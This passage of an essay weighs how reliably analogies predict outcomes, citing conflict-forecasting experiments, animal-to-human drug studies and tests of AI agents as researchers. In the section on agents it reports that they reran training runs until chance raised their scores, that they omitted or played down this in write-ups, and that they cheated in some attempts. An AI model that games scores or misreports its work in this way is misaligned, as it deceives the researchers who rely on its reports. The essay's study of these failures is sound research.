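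To judge how strongly an analogy supports a conclusion, we need to know how often conclusions drawn from similar analogies have turned out true. Researchers have measured something close to this for forecasts of human conflicts and for medical treatments tested on animals.

### Forecasting with several analogies

Green and Armstrong asked experts to predict how eight real conflicts had ended, with the details disguised where necessary. In one, artists had occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. In another, a country was threatening to bomb its neighbour's new dam. The experts chose from three to six possible outcomes for each conflict. Those who used their unaided judgment were right 32 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for guessing.

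Other experts used a procedure called structured analogies. They described as many similar conflicts as they could, listed the similarities and differences, rated each conflict's similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its ending to one of the possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the conflict each expert rated most similar as the forecast, rather than the expert's own prediction. These forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of the time for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one.

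The evidence is modest. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but the gains ranged from 2 percentage points to 42. In the eighth, a nurses' pay dispute, the unaided experts did better, by 73 to 57 per cent. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They also included people who had tried and failed to think of an analogy in the unaided group, although they report that these people did slightly better than the rest of the group. With only eight conflicts, one or two unusual cases could change the result noticeably.

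Even so, the experiment shows analogies helping with prediction under fairly favourable conditions. The experts compared conflicts with other conflicts whose endings they knew. Green and Armstrong also retell a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team expected to need between 18 and 30 months to prepare a school curriculum. A colleague, asked about similar projects, recalled that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's team took eight. (People presumably retell the story because the comparison proved right.)

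Forecasters have no comparable list for AI systems that are more capable than people. They can compare such a system with evolution, a new species, a corporation or a nuclear weapon, but these analogies are distant and suggest different conclusions. A forecaster free to choose among them can find support for almost any prediction. The structured forecasts were wrong more than half the time, even though they were made under much better conditions.

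### From mice to patients

Animal testing relies on an unusually well-founded analogy between species, because people and mice share much of their biology. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, followed 367 treatments that researchers had tried on animals. For 281 of these, at least ten years had passed since the first animal experiment. Of that group, half reached a study in humans, 40 per cent reached a randomised trial, and 5 per cent won regulatory approval.

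Ineichen and colleagues also report 86 per cent agreement between positive results in animals and in humans. This is the ratio of how often human studies came out positive to how often animal studies of the same treatments did. It isn't the chance that a treatment that works in mice will work in people, so it may conflict less with the 5 per cent than it seems to. Ineichen and colleagues also suspect that weak designs in both kinds of study produced unreliable successes, and many early human trials were small and had no control group.

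Duhem's complaint about models applies to some of these treatments. In 49 cases, the first animal experiment came after the first human trial, so it could not have led to the trial. The sample probably also favours success. Ineichen and colleagues found the treatments through reviews of how well animal results carry over to people, and researchers may be more likely to write such reviews in fields where some treatments have worked.

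*Animal to human translation* (2019) describes three other follow-up studies that show how strongly the choice of sample can affect the rate. About a third of highly cited animal studies led to randomised trials. Of 101 articles that announced promising treatments based on animal data, 16 led to clinical trials. The third study began with 51 applications for permission to experiment on animals and found very little that reached patients, although it allowed only ten years for this. The three studies did not all measure the same thing, but the rate fell as the sample came closer to including everything researchers had attempted, as survivorship bias would predict.

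The definition of success matters just as much. Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues (2026), in *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, reviewed 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries in small animals, mostly rats and mice. One study in five led to a human trial. They then traced the fate of 83 drugs:

| What counts as success | Drugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First drug of its kind approved for the injury tested in animals | 3 | 3.6% |
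| Also drugs approved for that injury with reservations, such as copies of an earlier type | 7 | 8.4% |
| Also drugs approved only in certain countries | 12 | 14.5% |
| Also drugs approved for a different condition | 41 | 49.4% |

All 83 drugs came from studies that had led to human trials, so the success rate among all drugs tested on animals is presumably lower. Popularity with researchers did not guarantee success either. Progesterone was among the drugs that moved most often from animal studies of brain injury to human trials, but two large trials, together involving about 2,000 patients, found no benefit.

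Scientists still disagree about what such figures mean. *The 5% Problem* (2026) reviews qualified defences of animal models as well as calls to replace them. Approval is a demanding standard, and an animal study can be right about how a disease works without producing a usable drug. But even with the shared ancestry of animals and humans, controlled experiments and decades of practice, medical researchers don't treat a result in mice as proof that a drug will help people. A comparison between AI and something in nature usually has none of these advantages, so it deserves less trust as a forecast.

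### Can AI agents do the testing?

AI agents might provide a quick, reliable way to test speculative analogies, which would help more than any argument about base rates. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from one of two AI models. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

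Agents working alone do much worse when they have to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no real gain.

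Both agents overstated their results in their write-ups. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a higher score. Sol left this out, and Fable 5 mentioned it only in passing. Both wrote at length about methods that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. The inventors of animal-based algorithms had also presented old ideas as new, but an agent can produce such reports much faster. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check everything carefully.

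A quicker screening test can add more work than it saves if it passes too many sterile analogies. In the earlier example, screening 1,000 analogies took 200 weeks and sent 107 on to a two-week test, for a total of 414 weeks. Suppose an agent does the screening in a tenth of the time but passes 40 per cent of the sterile analogies instead of 10 per cent. Screening then takes 20 weeks, but 404 analogies go on to the two-week test, and the total doubles to 828 weeks. Only 2 per cent of those that pass are fruitful, which is hardly better than with no screening.

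The prospects are better when an automatic score decides whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception and flattery. An agent would propose a training method, spend about half an hour training a small model with it, and get a score from a separate program. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, not counting the training, while the human researchers in the study earned $150 an hour.

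On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of the 39, the agent reran the same method in the hope of getting a better score by chance, as in Epoch's test. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as best came from cheating.

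They warn that their results may not extend to research whose success is hard to measure. Other evaluations support the warning. In the two case studies behind *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), agents completed the engineering for two unpublished papers, but the papers' authors rejected the results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six newer models on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

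Agents have therefore made some analogies much easier to test than others. An agent can take a new way of training a model, such as one the comparison with vaccination might suggest, and try it in an afternoon. But if an analogy predicts what will happen when AI systems become far more capable than today's, an agent has no score to improve, and a persuasive write-up may do more harm than good.

### Practical rules

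A researcher with a new analogy can begin by stating the claim without the analogy. Someone who thinks an AI system will behave like an invasive species should be able to explain what the system will do, and why, to a listener who has never heard of invasive species. If they can't, they don't yet have a claim to test.

The next step is to write down, before running any experiment, what result would count as failure. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method and reasons before training began, and the system then locked the description so that the agent could not adjust it to fit the outcome. People can do the same with a dated note. Someone who took the vaccine comparison literally could have written that it would fail if treated models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction. Treated models do misbehave in that case, so the literal comparison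 fails, though the method remains useful. The note should also set a limit on time or money, because supporters of a failing idea can always think of one more experiment.

Anyone forecasting by analogy should collect several analogies before considering what they imply. Green and Armstrong's procedure is easy to copy. Forecasters list the cases, note each one's similarities to and differences from the current situation, rate how close it is, and only then look at the outcomes. If the closest cases had different outcomes, or nobody can find a case with a known outcome, the forecast should be correspondingly vague.

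The time researchers spend on an analogy should grow with the evidence for it. A day's work needs little justification beyond curiosity, but a year's work should wait until someone outside the project has checked a result, particularly if an AI agent produced it. A regulator who has to act on an untested analogy can choose measures that are easy to reverse, name the finding that would show the analogy to be wrong, and set a date to review it.

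Finally, researchers should keep a log of the analogies they pursue, including the ones they abandon. An entry needs only the date, the source and target, the feature carried over, the planned test, and later the outcome and the reason for stopping. Researchers should make the entry when work begins, because those who wait until the end will forget many of the failures. Few researchers have any incentive to publicise their failures, but a funder could ask for the log with each grant report and release the combined figures without names. Chen and colleagues' system already recorded all 1,601 attempts, good and bad, and similar systems could note which ideas began as analogies. A few hundred entries from across the field would give AI safety researchers a better estimate of *p* than the history of physics can.
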